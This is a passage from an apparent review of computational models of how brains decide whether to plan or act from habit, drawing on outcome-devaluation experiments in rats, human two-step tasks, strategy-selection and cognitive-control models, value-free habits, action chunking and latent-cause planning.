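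Keramati and colleagues gave simulated animals 40 or 240 training trials, then devalued the food from a reward of 1 to a penalty of 1. The animals trained for 40 trials were still planning, and they immediately stopped preferring the lever. Those trained for 240 trials had stopped planning after nearly 100, and they kept pressing as before. Viejo, Girard and Khamassi later replicated the devaluation result with their own implementation.

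The persistence doesn't last, however. Because the test withholds food, average reward drifts toward zero, so the simulated animal forgoes less reward by taking time to plan. The cached values of the two actions also move closer together. Eventually the benefit of planning exceeds the forgone reward, and the animal starts to plan again and stops preferring the lever. The model therefore predicts that an overtrained animal will begin to hesitate partway through the test, and that its choices will change at the same point.

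This rule estimates the benefit of planning entirely from cached values. For an overtrained rat whose food has just become aversive, the actual benefit is large, but devaluation doesn't change the cached values, so the estimate stays near zero. Similarly, hearing about the parcel changes neither the spread of the commuter's cached values nor the average reward, so under this rule the commuter turns for home without planning. Keramati and colleagues concede that people can often override a habit when someone tells them of a change, and that their model cannot represent this.

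That limitation lets the rule avoid most of the regress about deciding whether to think. The brain does the laborious updating of means and variances after the previous action, so they are already stored when the next choice arises, and it can judge whether planning is worthwhile without starting to plan. But the rule needs a second strong assumption, that planning gives the exact value of each action. This is wrong at the very start of a new task, when neither system has learned anything, yet the rule still favors planning.

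The model also reproduces some findings about reaction times. In one experiment, people learned by trial and error which of two signals required them to touch the screen, and then the experimenters reversed the rule without warning. People responded slowly while they searched for the rule, quickly once they had learned it, and slowly again after the reversal. The model's simulated deliberation times followed the same pattern. The model does less well on Hick's law, the finding that unpracticed people's reaction times rise with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. Its deliberation times rise linearly instead, though it does reproduce the finding that the effect disappears with practice.

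### Planning part of the way

In the models described so far, either the habit system or the planning system supplies each action's value. *The Mixed Instrumental Controller* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi, 2013) instead proposes a single controller that starts with cached values and weighs whether improving them by mental simulation is worth the time and effort. If it isn't, the controller acts at once. The same process therefore produces both habitual and planned choices, and the brain needs no separate mechanism to choose between them.

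Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, specify how the two kinds of value could combine within one evaluation. Like Drummond and Niv's chess player, the agent simulates k steps ahead and then uses a cached value for everything beyond. They call this "plan-until-habit". For a single simulated path,

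Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k Q_habit(s′, a′)

where the r terms are the simulated rewards and s′ is the situation reached after k steps. If two simulated steps bring rewards of 1 and 2, the cached value of what follows is 5 and γ is 0.9, the action is worth 1 + 1.8 + 4.05 = 6.85. Setting k to zero gives pure caching, and a large enough k gives pure planning.

Under this scheme, a person can plan and still miss a change of goal. Suppose a commuter thinks two junctions ahead and relies on cached values beyond that. The commuter will notice a closed road at the next corner but not that home has lost its value tonight, because home is ten junctions away.

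The original two-step task can't detect such a strategy because it has too few steps. Keramati and colleagues added a third. Participants chose twice, and each choice led to its usual destination 70% of the time. The reward sat in one of four final locations, stayed there for about five trials and then jumped to another. An unusual second transition led to a location that was easier to reach by making the other first choice. The strategies therefore recommend different first choices after a win:

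| Transitions on the winning trial | Two steps of planning | One step, then cached value | Cached value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen people had two seconds for each response, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, the model that best fitted first choices mixed full planning with plan-until-habit and included no pure caching. The hurried group relied more on plan-until-habit. At the second choice, where only one step remained, the weight on cached values was 0.37 in the group with more time and 0.59 in the hurried group. People who cut their planning short at the first choice also tended to rely on cached values at the second.

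These groups are small, and in the comparison after unrewarded trials, the hurried group showed no more sign of plan-until-habit than the other group did. More important for a cost-benefit theory, a deadline of 0.7 seconds may make deep planning impossible, in which case the hurried group's behavior wouldn't show that they had judged further thought not worth the effort.

### Comparing the payoffs of whole strategies

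In 2018 Kool, Gershman and Cushman, in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, tried to separate willingness to plan from ability. On their proposal, the brain estimates how much reward each system tends to earn in a given kind of task and subtracts an effort cost from the planner's figure. Roughly, it favors planning when

(reward expected from planning) − (effort of planning) > (reward expected from cached values)

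Suppose planning earns 6 points a trial and cached values earn 5.2. Planning is better if its effort is equivalent to losing 0.5 points, but not if a longer plan raises that to 1. Unlike VPI, these quantities describe a whole strategy, so the brain doesn't need to know which action a plan might change. It could cache estimates of them instead of calculating them before each choice. Kool and colleagues leave open how the brain learns these estimates. Reward may reinforce the strategy that produced it, or people may judge effort from rough cues about how hard a task looks.

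The experiments extended the spaceship task. On easy trials, participants chose one of three ships, each of which went to a different planet. On hard trials, they first chose between two space stations, each of which led to a pair of ships, so the first choice required planning one step further ahead. Participants could reach any planet on either kind of trial.

In the first experiment, the planning weight w averaged 0.70 on easy trials and 0.50 at the first choice of hard ones. It was back at 0.71 by the second choice of a hard trial, when one layer was left. Participants also earned fewer points on hard trials. But they had only two seconds per choice and may not have remembered where the stations led.

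The second experiment allowed ten seconds and gave more training. It also added 12 probe trials, on which one planet held a diamond worth 200 points and the others held nothing. An ordinary planet was never worth more than 9 points. Participants who knew the map could find the diamond, and it was found on 92% of easy probes and 88% of hard ones. On ordinary hard trials, w still dropped, even among the 54 people who never missed a diamond.

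Two explanations had not been ruled out. The reward came later on hard trials, and planning at the first choice raised earnings less than planning at the second. The third experiment equalized the delay and changed the payoffs so that planning did not increase earnings at any stage. The fourth used the same payoffs with ten-second deadlines and probes. Each experiment had about a hundred participants.

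| Experiment | Time per choice | Planning raises earnings | w, easy trials | w, first choice on hard trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | Yes | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10 seconds | Yes | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2 seconds | No | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 10 seconds | No | 0.61 | 0.50 |

In all four experiments, people planned less when the plan was longer. They also planned less in the fourth experiment than in the second, where planning increased their reward. Both results are consistent with people weighing the effort of planning against its benefits. The probes are good evidence that participants knew the map, but finding a route to one named planet is easier than remembering three drifting rewards and working backward from the best one, so some of the difference could still be due to ability.

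The last two experiments also do not fit well with a strict version of the theory. If planning takes effort and brings no extra reward, w should fall toward zero, but it stayed around one half. Perhaps participants started with an estimate of planning's value from tasks where it does increase reward, and 200 trials were too few to correct it.

The uncertainty model can explain much of the same pattern without any penalty for effort. An extra layer of search adds noise to the planner's estimate, which favors the cache. In the experiments where planning didn't increase reward, the payoffs also changed slowly enough for cached values to catch up, which favors the cache too.

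Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, varied uncertainty and complexity separately. Their 24 participants made two choices per trial to win silver, red or blue tokens, whose cash values changed from trial to trial. In some blocks, an action led to its usual destination 90% of the time, and in others its two possible destinations were equally likely. The second choice offered either two or four options. The main measure was how often participants made the same choice as an ideal planner with full knowledge of the task, adjusted for the number of options.

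Kim and colleagues found that people tended to plan more when there were more options. They had expected the extra options to overwhelm planning and push people toward cached values, but people fell back on model-free control only when the transitions were also unpredictable. Of the 117 versions of their model they compared, the best combined the reliability of each system's predictions with a separate effect of complexity, and it clearly outperformed an earlier model based on reliability alone.

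This looks like the opposite of what Kool and colleagues found, but the two studies varied complexity in different ways: the space stations made the plan deeper, while the extra options made it wider. Extra options make planning harder, but they also spread experience over more actions, which makes the cached values less accurate. The token values also changed on every trial, so old cached values were a poor guide. A cost-benefit theory can explain the increase in planning if the benefit rose more than the cost, but without separate measurements of the two, it could have explained a decrease just as well.

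### Observations that would separate the models

The uncertainty model and the value-of-information model both reproduce the results of devaluation after overtraining, so those results can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ when an animal has two levers whose rewards differ in value. In the value-of-information model, published by Keramati and colleagues in 2011, long training separates the cached values until better information is useless, and the animal should become insensitive to devaluation. In the uncertainty model, the difference in value doesn't matter, and the animal should keep planning because it has two actions for two foods. When the two rewards are equally good, both models predict continued planning, and rats trained at length with pellets on one lever and sugar solution on the other did remain sensitive to devaluation. Keramati and colleagues knew of no test with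 unequal rewards.

Another test would change only the planner's knowledge. Keramati and colleagues suggest briefly training a rat to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze, then placing it directly in that arm a few times with the food missing or unpredictable. The rat never stands at the fork during this phase, so its cached values for turning stay the same. It then starts from the opposite end of the maze, where the turn it learned leads away from the food's location. If the brain compares uncertainties, the rat may make the learned turn, because the planner's estimate has become less certain. If the brain compares VPI with average reward, the rat should still go to the food's location, and slightly more reliably than before, because its average reward has fallen.

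The models also differ in how they explain why some animals must taste a devalued food before they stop working for it. Keramati and colleagues take the usual view that the planner learns the food's new value through tasting. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting makes the planner's estimate more certain, which allows planning to take control from the caching system. They predict that an animal with a damaged caching system would stop working for the food without having to taste it.

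Response times are evidence about whether the brain plans constantly. In the uncertainty model, the brain plans on every trial, so practice should not shorten deliberation. Models in which the brain plans only when planning seems worthwhile predict that deliberation shrinks as cached values improve and returns when they become unreliable. The existing data fit these models better, but planning could also become faster with practice, so a shorter pause doesn't prove that planning has stopped.

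Three of the models make different predictions about larger rewards. In the uncertainty model, larger rewards don't change the choice between habit and planning. In the 2011 model, a lasting rise in all rewards raises VPI and R̄ in proportion, so the choice stays the same once R̄ has adjusted. If only the surrounding rewards rise, planning should decrease. Boedecker and colleagues used this mechanism to simulate the finding that promising people large rewards can worsen their performance on problems that need creativity. The strategy-level account of Kool and colleagues treats effort as a penalty that need not grow with the reward, so higher stakes should produce more planning wherever planning earns more than cached values. They had tested this prediction in 2017.

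## The view that agents learn when to think

The strategy-level account of Kool and colleagues needs an estimate of how much reward planning usually brings in a given kind of task, and it leaves open how the brain gets one. Practice is an obvious source. An agent sometimes thinks before choosing and sometimes doesn't, sees the outcome and the time taken, and gradually learns which features of a situation indicate that thinking is worthwhile. At the next choice, it only has to recognize those features and perhaps add up a few learned numbers. It doesn't estimate what further thought would reveal about the current options.

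The exact policy for choosing mental operations is usually infeasible to compute. *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (2025) describes the hypothesis that the brain approximates it by reinforcement learning, applied to mental operations instead of outward actions.

### Matching strategies to problems

Part of the idea came from computer science, where a program with several algorithms for one job has to pick the one that suits its input. Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, treated this as a case of metareasoning and argued that people face the same problem when choosing among mental strategies. Lieder and Griffiths developed the proposal in full in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017).

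In their model a person describes each problem by a few features f that are easy to perceive, such as the number of options or the range of payoffs. For every strategy s, the person learns to predict the reward it will bring and the time it will take, and combines the two:

VOC(s) ≈ Σ w_R f − γ Σ w_T f

The sums run over the features. Each strategy has its own reward weights w_R and time weights w_T, and γ is the opportunity cost of a second, which the person estimates from the reward earned per second so far. (VOC here is a strategy's whole expected payoff after costs, and not the improvement over acting at once, but the ranking of strategies comes out the same.)

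Suppose the commuter's only feature is "errand", which is 1 on evenings with an errand and 0 otherwise. The commuter has learned from experience that taking the usual road without thinking earns 9 − 8 × errand, while planning earns 10 and takes 30 seconds. If each second is worth 0.1, the net value of planning is 10 − 30 × 0.1 = 7. Taking the usual road without thinking is therefore better than planning on an ordinary evening, when it earns 9, but worse on an errand evening, when it earns 1.

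The person holds a probability distribution for each weight and revises it after every outcome by Bayesian regression. To choose, the person draws a value at random from each distribution and uses whichever strategy scores highest with those values. With this method, called Thompson sampling, the person occasionally tries strategies whose worth is uncertain, and does so less often as the distributions narrow.

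To find out whether people use features, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 participants two ways of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort sweeps back and forth swapping neighbors, and is quick when the list is short or almost in order. Merge sort combines short sorted runs into longer ones, and is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. After practicing on 11 lists of at most 32 numbers, participants saw new lists of up to 64 numbers and said which method they would use, knowing that they would have to carry out one of their choices. They picked merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, but only 30% of the long, nearly sorted ones and 27% of the short ones.

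Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so a person who learned only which method was better on average would have used it every time. About 83% of participants instead adapted their choice to the list, as did 70.5% of simulated participants in the model. Most versions of the earlier theories did not reproduce this result, though an older model that groups problems into categories reached 59% once Lieder and Griffiths gave it categories designed for the task. The result is good evidence that people take a list's features into account, but weaker evidence that they learned from experience how much those features matter, because participants had just carried out both methods step by step and could have reasoned about which would take longer.

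Two further experiments examined how much people think. In the first, participants worked in four-minute blocks and clicked to reveal the possible payoffs of gambles. Examining the gambles took time away from the next problem, and the best policy was to pick at random when every payoff was large and skip all other problems. From the first block to the last, the share of problems on which participants looked at any payoff fell from 37% to 19%, and they earned more points per second.

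Boredom could have the same effect, so the second experiment changed the incentive in the opposite direction. Participants began with a mixture of gambles for up to 100 points and gambles for up to 10. Then the large gambles disappeared, leaving the small ones as the only way to win points. Participants examined 49% of the small gambles at first and 59% two blocks later, while they inspected fewer payoffs on problems that offered only losses. The gradual change fits a learned rule, but someone who judged afresh whether thinking was worthwhile would also have needed time to notice that the large gambles were gone, so some delay is consistent with either view.

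The model doesn't always fit people's choices best. In an older experiment by Rieskamp and Otto, people chose between investments in a setting where one strategy was best throughout. A simpler model, which learns only how well each strategy does on average, fitted those choices better. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the comparison depends on assuming that people had just two strategies.

They also propose a test that resembles outcome devaluation, with speed or accuracy as the outcome that loses its value. Suppose a second of the commuter's time is suddenly worth 0.02 instead of 0.1. A commuter with separate predictions of reward and time can recalculate at once, so planning is now worth 10 − 0.6 = 9.4, which is more than 9 even on an ordinary evening. A commuter who has stored only the net value of planning, 7, cannot separate out the part due to time. The learned rule for when to plan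 then relies on an outdated cached value, and the commuter will keep taking the usual road until new experience raises it.

### The Learned Value of Control model

Choosing a strategy is all or nothing, but people can also concentrate more or less hard. In the Stroop task, for example, a participant sees the word RED in green ink and has to name the ink, which means suppressing the automatic tendency to read the word. Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, model how people learn to set the strength of such control. The learned value of applying control c in situation s is

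LVOC(s, c) = w₀ + Σ w_k f_k(s) + Σ v_l c_l + Σ Σ u_kl f_k(s) c_l − cost(c) − w_T T

The f_k are features of the situation, such as the color of the ink, and the c_l are the strengths of the different kinds of control. The weights v give the usual value of each kind, and the weights u give the extra value it has when a feature is present. T is the response time. The intrinsic cost rises with the strength of control as exp(a|c| + b), where a and b are constants fitted to the data.

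The terms without c don't affect the choice, so only v, u and the costs matter. A simple example has one feature and one kind of control that runs from 0 to 1, and it leaves out response time. In this example, v is 0.5, u is 3 and the cost is exp(2c − 1). When the feature is absent, any control above 0 adds more cost than value, so the best setting is 0. When the feature is present, each unit of control is worth 3.5, and the best setting is about 0.78.

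After each experience e, which includes the situation, the control applied, the reward and the time taken, the model updates its beliefs about all the weights w by Bayes' rule:

P(w | e₁, …, e_t) ∝ P(e_t | w) × P(w | e₁, …, e_t−1)

In simple tasks this amounts to Bayesian linear regression. The model then draws a few sets of weights from the updated distribution (two in the simulations), averages them and picks the control with the highest predicted value. In the Stroop simulations, it starts from the previous trial's level of control and adjusts it in small steps. Lieder and colleagues therefore expect people in a hurry to carry over the level of control they used last.

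They compared the model with five published experiments. In one, participants searched for a letter T that always appeared inside a green circle, and they got faster over time. When the T began to appear in circles of any color, they were slower to find it outside the green one. The model predicted this pattern without any parameters being fitted to the data, although people seem to have lost their preference for green faster than it predicted.

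The other four experiments used conflict tasks like Stroop. People named ink colors faster and more accurately when those colors had earned money. They exerted more control over words that usually appeared in a mismatched color. In a task with distracting squares on either side of a target, a reward after an easy trial sped up the next easy trial, while a reward after a trial with conflict slowed it. The model reproduced the direction of this effect but predicted a size of 7 milliseconds, compared with 27 in the data.

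The fifth result is the most useful for the theory. Participants named animals in pictures that had the right or wrong name printed across them. For some species the name was usually wrong, and people learned to exert more control when they saw those species. They did the same with new pictures of those species. Someone who had stored a separate value for each picture would have had no value for the new ones.

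In the three experiments where Lieder and colleagues compared their model with two simpler learning models, the simpler models fitted the data worse. In the conflict tasks, though, the simpler models could only switch control fully on or off, which may explain some of the difference.

None of these tasks requires planning. In *How do people learn how to plan?*, Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested a closely related model on 39 people who each solved 31 route problems. The payoff at every location was hidden, and participants lost one point each time they clicked to reveal one, so each click stood for one step of planning. This model learned the value of a click from 56 features, including how uncertain the payoff was and how often the person had already clicked there.

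On average, the model's learning curve closely followed the participants'. But the model kept planning long after people would have stopped, and it discovered the best strategy only 12% of the time, compared with 54% for participants. It matched people more closely when Jain and colleagues added a separate rule that stops planning once the best route found so far looks good enough. This is awkward for the theory, because a learned value of thinking should itself determine when to stop. People also differed a good deal. Of the 39 participants, 25 did well from the start, and a model that chooses among ready-made strategies described their performance better than one that learns the value of single clicks.

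*Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024) points out that researchers know little about how people acquire ready-made strategies. A learner that controls individual mental operations could in principle assemble them into new strategies.

### A network that learns which thoughts to have

Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) built such a learner in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*. They used a recurrent neural network, whose activity at each moment depends on its new input and its own previous activity. The network can take physical actions, such as choosing a snack, and "mental" actions, which change nothing outside it. A mental action queries a separate module that represents memory or an internal model of the world. The answer arrives with the network's next input, and each query slightly reduces the network's reward.

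Chen and colleagues trained the network over more than ten million simulated trials, adjusting its connections to increase total reward, meaning payoffs minus penalties for queries. They then froze the connections, so the network could adapt to a new problem only through changes in its activity. Slow learning across many problems had produced a fast procedure for thinking about each one.

The agent first had to choose between two or three snacks. Earlier experiments had tracked people's eyes during such choices, and Chen and colleagues treat each look at a snack as a moment of thought about it. Each query gave the agent a noisy estimate of a snack's value, and switching between snacks carried an extra penalty. Researchers already had an optimal symbolic model for this task, which explicitly represents an estimate of each snack's value and the precision of that estimate. The optimal policy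 favors snacks whose values are still uncertain and concentrates on the two that look best.

The network and the human participants showed both tendencies, and when choosing among three snacks, they gradually stopped attending to the worst one. Chen and colleagues could read the symbolic model's value estimates and their precision almost perfectly from the network's activity, even though nobody had programmed value estimates into it.

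The network's activity also resembled recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques, a region behind the eyes that represents the value of options. While a monkey chose between two pictures, activity there alternated between representing one picture's value and the other's, and the network's activity did the same. Both alternated more on trials that ended in an error and less when the chosen option was valuable. In a second set of recordings, the value of the first picture a monkey looked at appeared first, and the activity pattern that encoded it rotated as the second picture's value appeared. The network matched this too, but Chen and colleagues dictated the order of its queries for that comparison. The second match therefore concerns how the network represents values and provides little evidence about how monkeys choose what to think about.

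In a planning task, people had 15 seconds to find a rewarding path through a branching tree of 11 locations, and could see a location's reward only while looking at it. Both people and the network tended to look next along the paths that had earned the most so far, and the network's preference grew stronger when queries were penalized more heavily. Both also went back to locations near the start, which an optimal planner with perfect memory would not need to do. Only people returned to the preceding location more often than chance. Chen and colleagues built in some of the resemblance by not letting the network query a location before the one leading to it.

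In another task, people had to judge offers by mentally running through a loop of nine objects. When a trial started one object earlier, their brain activity followed a similar but delayed sequence, as if they were simulating the loop step by step. The network showed the same delay, and it simulated the next object in the loop 97% of the time. However, early training had penalized it for simulating objects off the route.

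For each task, Chen and colleagues set the penalty for a query by hand and trained a separate network. Their results are good evidence that a standard learning method can teach a network to control its thinking sensibly without anyone specifying the strategy. The experiments don't test whether a network trained on one task would think sensibly in another.

### What a learned rule gains and gives up

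The main advantage of this view is that it answers the regress about deciding whether to think. Lieder and Griffiths propose that the mind learns the value of a strategy instead of computing it, and estimate that a small neural network could score all the available strategies in a fraction of a second. The model of Chen and colleagues has no separate controller, because the same network takes in the answer to one query and selects the next. Both accounts still leave something unexplained, since Lieder and Griffiths supply the features by hand and Chen and colleagues supply the module that answers queries.

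Like any compiled rule, a learned rule for when to think may not suit the case at hand. Suppose the commuter has only ever driven home on ordinary evenings. The weight on "errand" for the usual road is still at its starting value of, say, zero instead of −8. Tonight the commuter knows about the parcel but drives home anyway, because the usual road scores 9 and planning scores 7. More ordinary evenings wouldn't change this weight, because the "errand" feature is 0 on all of them. The commuter has to get some errands wrong, or at least try planning them, before the rule improves.

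Even plentiful experience can mislead. The Learned Value of Control model adds up the effects of separate features, so it makes mistakes when control is worthwhile with either of two features alone but not with both. People have made the same mistake in the laboratory. Such errors can lead to too much thought as well as too little. Lieder and colleagues imagine someone who has learned to write carefully about a sensitive subject, and who starts composing the perfect reply to an email about it five minutes before giving a talk.

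This dependence on history separates the view from the value-of-computation account. Two commuters might both know about the parcel, expect the same benefit from planning and lose the same amount by stopping to think. They should do the same thing if they weigh the benefit against the loss at the junction. But if they follow learned rules, the one who has often run errands on the way home should plan, and the other may well not.

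## Views on which persistence after a goal change is not saved effort

An agent can persist in its old behavior even when it has put full effort into planning. The commuter may have worked out the way to the depot and still turn for home, because repetition has strengthened that habit or because the turn is part of a routine that runs to its end. Or the commuter may plan carefully, but with a mental model of the evening that omits the parcel. If any of these accounts is right, persistence is not evidence that the agent judged planning not worth the effort.

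### Habits that store no value

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argue that a habit contains no estimate of reward, not even an old one. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, describe a habit as a tendency to repeat whatever one has often done in a given situation, regardless of how it turned out. After each choice, the strength H of every available action changes by

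H ← H + α_H (c − H)

where c is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others, and α_H is the learning rate. The rule has no term for reward.

Suppose α_H is 0.01 and the commuter starts with no habit. After 250 drives home in a row, the left turn has a strength of 0.919. Tonight the commuter drives home without the parcel and gains nothing. A model-free learner would lower its stored value for the left turn, but here the strength rises to 0.920 because the commuter has turned left once more. Only turning right can weaken the habit, and it would take 65 right turns in a row to make the right turn the stronger one. Miller and colleagues used even slower learning rates, such as 0.001, at which a habit needs about 6,000 trials to reach full strength, according to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024).

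The agent chooses by a weighted combination of these habit strengths and the values that a goal-directed system computes. Since the habit system learns from every action, including planned ones, a planner that keeps making the same choice also trains a habit. In one simulation by Miller and colleagues, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, and after 1,000 trials the two swapped. The goal-directed system soon favored B. The habit system kept favoring A long after the swap, until the agent had been choosing B more consistently.

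The theory also explains why some reward schedules produce habits faster than others. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of earning food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after an unpredictable wait, and the next press collects it. If one press in 11 delivers a pellet, a rat that presses 20 times a minute at random moments earns about 1.8 pellets a minute, and pressing twice as fast doubles that to 3.6. If food instead becomes available 30 seconds after the last pellet on average, the rat again earns about 1.8 pellets a minute, but pressing twice as fast raises this only to 1.9.

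Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, credits Miller and colleagues with noticing that this difference could explain why interval schedules produce habits more readily. In their model, the goal-directed system has more influence when reward depends strongly on what the animal does. On an interval schedule, extra pressing barely changes the reward, so the habit takes over sooner. Bogacz's own, slightly different explanation assumes that the goal-directed system predicts reward will rise in proportion to pressing. This is wrong on an interval schedule, so the system's predictions are less certain and the habit gets more weight. This version combines value-free habits with the reliability view.

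Recordings from mice suggest that the brain has a suitable learning signal. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. In the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine rose when the mice moved. The rise shrank as they learned which movement went with which sound, and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Rewards larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the dopamine response. When the researchers triggered dopamine release in this region during a choice, the mice became biased toward repeating that choice. But their modeling indicates that this signal can't teach an animal to seek reward without ordinary reward learning alongside it.

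Repetition alone does not always produce a habit, though. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes an experiment by Thrailkill and colleagues in which rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever while a tone was on. Different groups had 4, 22 or 66 training sessions. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing in every group.

Higher stakes can overcome a value-free habit without prompting more planning. Suppose the commuter weights habit at 0.6 and goals at 0.4, and tonight the depot is worth 1 and home nothing. The left turn scores 0.6 × 0.92 = 0.55 and the right turn 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so the commuter goes home. If the parcel is worth five times as much, the right turn scores 2 and the commuter goes to the depot. The commuter knows the way to the depot in both cases and does no extra thinking in the second. On a cost-benefit account, higher stakes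 correct the error by prompting more planning, which should slow responses.

More time should reduce errors whether the commuter is saving effort or acting from a value-free habit. In Bogacz's simulations, the habit system is faster, so after a reversal it prepares the old action first and the goal-directed system then overrides it. A reminder would better distinguish the two explanations. If the commuter hasn't planned because planning takes effort, being told "turn right for the parcel" removes most of that effort and should prevent the error. The reminder doesn't weaken a value-free habit, so a commuter with a strong habit should still sometimes turn left, especially in a hurry.

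### Actions that fuse into sequences

In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (2013), Dezfouli and Balleine proposed that a habit is a series of actions that practice has joined into one unit, or chunk. A planner still chooses what to do, but its options include chunks as well as single actions. This makes planning much easier, since "drive home" is a single option however many junctions it includes. The drawback is that the planner evaluates the chunk as a whole and not the individual actions inside it.

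Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, distinguish two kinds of error in habitual action sequences. One is a slip during execution. For example, the roads to the depot and to home are the same for the first mile, so a commuter who sets out for the depot makes the first few turns of the drive home, then automatically completes the rest of that drive. Similarly, monkeys trained to press a series of buttons for a reward finish the series even when the reward arrives partway through.

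The other kind of persistence is a planning mistake, and it could explain why an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever after the food is devalued. During training, the rat presses the lever, eats from the food tray, and returns to the lever. After hundreds of repetitions, going to the tray and pressing the lever again become one sequence, with the food in the middle. Devaluing the food doesn't change the value of the sequence, so a planner that compares whole sequences keeps choosing it. With two levers, the rat may press either one after eating, so no fixed sequence forms and the rat remains sensitive to devaluation.

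A later result complicates this explanation. In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine (2023) trained rats to make two different responses, each to its own signal, for the same food. Both responses became insensitive to devaluation. Having two responses was therefore not enough to prevent habits, though perhaps each signal made the next action predictable enough for a sequence to form.

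Dezfouli and colleagues report more direct evidence of chunking in people. In their version of the two-step task, 15 participants made a first choice, landed on one of two slot machines and then pulled one of its two arms. Which arm was better on one machine did not predict which was better on the other. But when participants had just won and repeated their first choice, they tended to pull the same arm as before, even if they had landed on the other machine. They seem to have chosen both actions together. If they had simply come to prefer that arm, they would also have tended to pull it again after changing their first choice, which they did not.

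This is another reason to be careful with the planning weight w. A participant who repeats a whole winning sequence will repeat the first choice after a reward, whether the transition was usual or rare. Researchers attribute this pattern to model-free learning, but here it comes from a planner that chose the sequence as a chunk.

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested whether overtrained rats can recover. They trained 20 rats to press a lever for sugar solution until each had earned about 450 rewards, and then made half of them ill after they drank it. In a ten-minute test without reward, the two groups pressed equally often for the first five minutes, but the rats that had been ill pressed significantly less over the last five. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the sequences had broken down into single actions, which the rats could evaluate again.

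They predicted this recovery by arguing that chunks save time but cause errors, so they are worth using only while time is valuable. Keramati and colleagues' model, in which time also loses value once rewards stop, predicts the same recovery without chunks. Dezfouli and colleagues add that the missing rewards may have made the test seem like a new or unstable situation. The result is harder to explain with value-free habits alone, because repetition strengthens such habits even when presses go unrewarded.

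The sequence account includes saved effort in its explanation of why chunks form, but not of why a chunk persists on a particular occasion. The agent is still planning, but with units that are too large. Raising all the stakes tenfold should not change how much the agent relies on chunks, because the time saved and the errors both become ten times as important. It also doesn't make a chunk's outdated value more accurate.

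The timing of a pause or reminder should matter. Extra time before the first action need not help if the planner still treats the chunk as one option, but a pause between actions should help because the planner can stop a sequence that is under way. For the same reason, a reminder at the junction should work better than one at the office, even for a commuter who remembers both. The account also predicts that an agent will notice that an outcome has been devalued if the outcome comes after the chunk, but miss it if the outcome comes in the middle. An agent relying on stored model-free values would miss it in either place.

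### Planning with knowledge from the wrong context

An agent can persist without any habit. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (Garrett, Allan and Daw, 2023) simulates a rat that stores no action values and plans every choice. Unlike an ordinary planner, the rat assumes that the world may work differently on different occasions. It infers which hidden context, or latent cause, it is in from cues such as the surroundings, the presence of a lever and what follows each action. It keeps a separate model of the world for each context and updates only the model for the inferred context.

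In the simulations, the rat first learned to press a lever for pellets and then became ill after eating them. If it assigned the illness to the same context as the lever training, it updated its model of that context and later pressed less. If it assigned the illness to a new context, the old model still predicted a good pellet. When the rat returned to the lever, it planned correctly from the old model and kept pressing.

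Garrett and colleagues' simulated planner reproduces a puzzling result from real rats. Bouton and colleagues paired food with illness either in the box where the rats had learned to press a lever or somewhere else. The rats ate less of the food in both cases, but they pressed less only if the illness had happened in the same box. Researchers usually take this refusal to eat as proof that the devaluation worked, and conclude that an animal that keeps pressing is not using what it knows about the food. The simulated planner also refused the pellets and kept pressing. A test with food and no lever resembled the illness phase, so the planner used the model it had learned there.

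Overtraining has the same effect without a change of place. After 30 training trials, the simulated rats mostly assigned the illness to the original context, and they pressed less. After 60 trials, they more often assigned it to a new context, and devaluation no longer reduced pressing significantly. The model's prior favors few contexts, so it adds another only given evidence. A bad pellet is more surprising after a longer run of good ones, which makes it stronger evidence for a new context.

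Garrett and colleagues say that their model has more trouble with devaluation by satiety, because being full is a cue to the context and would tend to discourage pressing anyway. The model also has difficulty explaining why some animals keep pressing after the experimenter breaks the link between pressing and food. Garrett and colleagues expect that brains also use simpler methods and that persistence has several causes.

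Higher stakes don't help this kind of planner, because it believes that the lever leads to something good, and a larger reward makes pressing look even better. More time doesn't help either if the planner spends it searching the same wrong model, though it might if the planner uses it to work out which context applies. A reminder should work only if the planner connects it with the context of the test, so letting the rat taste the devalued food beside the lever should reduce pressing more than letting it taste the food in its home cage. If the rat were merely saving effort, there would be no obvious reason for the place to matter.

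### Control over habits as a cost-benefit decision

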